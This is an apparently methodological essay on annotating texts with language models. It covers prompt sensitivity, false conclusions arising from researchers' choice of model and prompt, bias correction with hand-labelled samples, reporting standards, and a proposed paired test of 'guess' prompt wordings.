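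Explicit classification rules helped most, raising agreement with the human labels by about 3.1 percentage points. Using standard wording for the labels added 1.6 points, and giving the model a role added 1.3. Defining the topic and asking for step-by-step reasoning each added about 0.6, and describing the study and its data added 0.3. These are averages over seven models with at most 27 billion parameters, so they may not hold for the strongest models.

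When two prompts give different labels for the same text, the cause may be an ambiguous text or an unclear labeling rule. A researcher who finds that 10% of labels change between prompts should read a sample of the affected texts before blaming the model. If human coders also disagree about them, a clearer rule will probably help more than another search for the best prompt wording.

### Why expert labels may still set the standard

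A text that both the coders and the models find difficult may still have a right answer. The three coders had no training for the tasks and did not discuss hard cases, so they and the models may sometimes have made the same mistake. A researcher who invents a concept also knows better than any model what it should cover. On this view, experts should settle the difficult cases, and a model that disagrees with them is wrong.

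Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, but labels from the strongest models still led to many wrong conclusions. Ambiguity therefore can't explain all of the models' errors, although some ambiguous texts must have remained because many of the tasks had only one annotator per text. Baumann and colleagues also found no significant link between how much human annotators agreed on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion.

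Nakamura and colleagues consulted five specialists, who labelled 20 texts from one of two studies. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed. The sample is small, but it suggests a compromise in which expert labels can set the standard wherever experts agree, and studies can report the remaining texts as ambiguous.

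### How the choice of prompt can change a conclusion

Most studies use labels to test a claim, and changing a few labels can change the result. Suppose a researcher compares 500 tweets about one rail company with 500 about another. With one prompt, the model labels 150 and 125 of them negative, and the difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). With a second prompt, the counts are 155 and 123, and the difference is significant (*p* = 0.02). A net change of seven labels in 1,000 made it significant. In Salinas and Morstatter's experiment, adding a single space changed a larger share of ChatGPT's answers.

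Baumann and colleagues call it "LLM hacking" when such choices lead to a false conclusion, whether or not the researcher intends it. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same statistical test on human labels and on labels from every combination of 18 models and at least five prompts.

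At least one combination produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference. For real differences, at least one combination hid the effect in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. These figures partly reflect the number of attempts. Ninety independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The combinations weren't independent, but a researcher who runs them all and reports only one still gets many chances at a false positive. With just the seven best models, false positives were still possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses.

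The 31% rate of wrong conclusions for the strongest models describes a researcher who picks a reasonable combination without looking at the result. It is an average of two error rates. With GPT-4o, labels showed a false difference in 26.3% of the cases without a real one. Where a difference did exist, they missed it in 31.7% of cases and reversed it in 4.3%:

$$\frac{26.3\% + (31.7\% + 4.3\%)}{2} \approx 31\%$$

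Random labels would score about 53% on this measure. Errors were most common when the result from human labels was close to the significance threshold.

Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt engineering accounted for less than 1% of the variation they could explain. This figure covers only two features, the presence of examples and the level of detail, and their statistical model explained just 15% of the total variation, so the result doesn't mean that wording is harmless. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts before the analysis, publishing that plan, and reporting the results of every combination tried.

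### Correcting estimates with a hand-labelled sample

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) offers a remedy called design-based supervised learning. The researcher hand-labels a random sample and uses it to correct the model's labels for all the texts. In its simplest form, the method replaces each label with

$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{y}_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)$$

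Here *ŷᵢ* is the model's label (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), *yᵢ* is the human label, *Sᵢ* is 1 if text *i* is in the sample and 0 if not, and *πᵢ* is text *i*'s chance of being sampled.

Suppose a model answers "yes" for 3,000 of 10,000 posts, and a researcher hand-labels a random 500, so *π* is 0.05. The human coders reject 30 of the model's "yes" labels in the sample and find 10 posts that it missed. Each correction counts 20 times, because each sampled post stands for 20 posts. The corrected share of "yes" is

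$$0.30 + \frac{20 \times (10 - 30)}{10{,}000} = 0.26$$

A rejected "yes" gets the value 1 − 20 = −19. This odd value is harmless because the method uses the values only in averages and regressions. Unlike a correction of the overall share, the method also works when the model makes more errors in one group of texts than in another.

The margin of error in this example is about 2.5 points, compared with 3.8 for the 500 hand labels alone. The model helps because it mislabels only 8% of the posts. If it mislabelled more than about 19%, this simple correction would make the margin wider than 3.8 points, and the researcher would do better to ignore the model's labels.

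That may partly explain why Baumann and colleagues found the method less useful than its inventors did. The 2023 paper reports low bias and reliable margins of error on 18 labelling tasks. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, this correction and a related one reduced false positives but missed up to 60 percentage points more real effects than an uncorrected mix of human and model labels. On average, using 1,000 hand labels and no model led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, less often than any method that used a model.

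The correction also requires accurate hand labels and a random sample. If a researcher hand-labels only the texts that look difficult, *πᵢ* is no longer known and the formula fails. The correction also doesn't improve the labels of individual texts outside the sample.

### What a study should report

Readers can judge a comparison, or repeat it, if the study gives:

- the exact prompt, including the system prompt, any output schema and the order of the labels
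- the model's full version name and the dates of the run
- the access route, meaning the app, the developer's API or another host, with any filter settings
- coverage for each class
- the rule for missing labels
- the number of prompts tried on each model, the texts used to choose among them, and the results of those not chosen

The last item is the easiest to leave out, and the 2023 ChatGPT study lacks it.

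### A test of "What is your guess"

The same principles apply to testing whether asking for a guess still matters. The test needs three wordings from 2023: "What is the sentiment of this text?", "Can you guess the sentiment of this text?" and "What is your guess for the sentiment of this text?" A fourth, "Can you tell me the sentiment of this text?", would separate the effect of "can you" from that of "guess". The prompts should otherwise be identical. Each should list the same labels, and none should tell the model that it may be wrong, to leave out warnings or to reply with only the label.

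The researcher would use 500 tweets, 500 forum posts and 500 interview transcripts, send each in a new conversation to five current models from different developers, and run everything twice. That makes 60,000 requests, which would cost less than $500 at the prices Ibrahim and Zaki paid. The second run would show how many replies change when the wording stays the same.

Since every text appears with every wording, the comparison can be paired. Let *b* be the number of texts that get a label only with the direct question, and *c* the number that get one only with "What is your guess". Texts that get a label with both or neither say nothing about the difference. If the wording has no effect, *b* and *c* should be about equal, and McNemar's test checks this with

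$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose that among 1,000 texts, the direct question gets 950 labels and the guess question gets 970, with *b* = 10 and *c* = 30. The statistic is 10, and *p* is about 0.002. Treating the two sets of replies as unrelated would give a *p* of 0.02, so pairing makes the test more sensitive. That sensitivity matters because current models rarely fail to give a label. In an exact version of the test, six texts that get a label from only one wording are enough for a significant result, if it is the same wording each time.

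Comparing five models on three tasks with several pairs of wordings takes dozens of tests, and some would be significant by chance. Aali and colleagues, who used the exact test on their prompts, adjusted for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. The researcher should also repeat the test with a few paraphrases of each question, in case the result depends on one particular wording.

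A researcher needs to compare accuracy separately on two groups of texts. For texts that the model labels under both wordings, McNemar's test can show whether asking for a guess changes how often the label is right. For texts that it labels only when asked to guess, the researcher can compare its accuracy with that of always choosing the more common label. If the guesses are no more accurate, the extra labels add no information.
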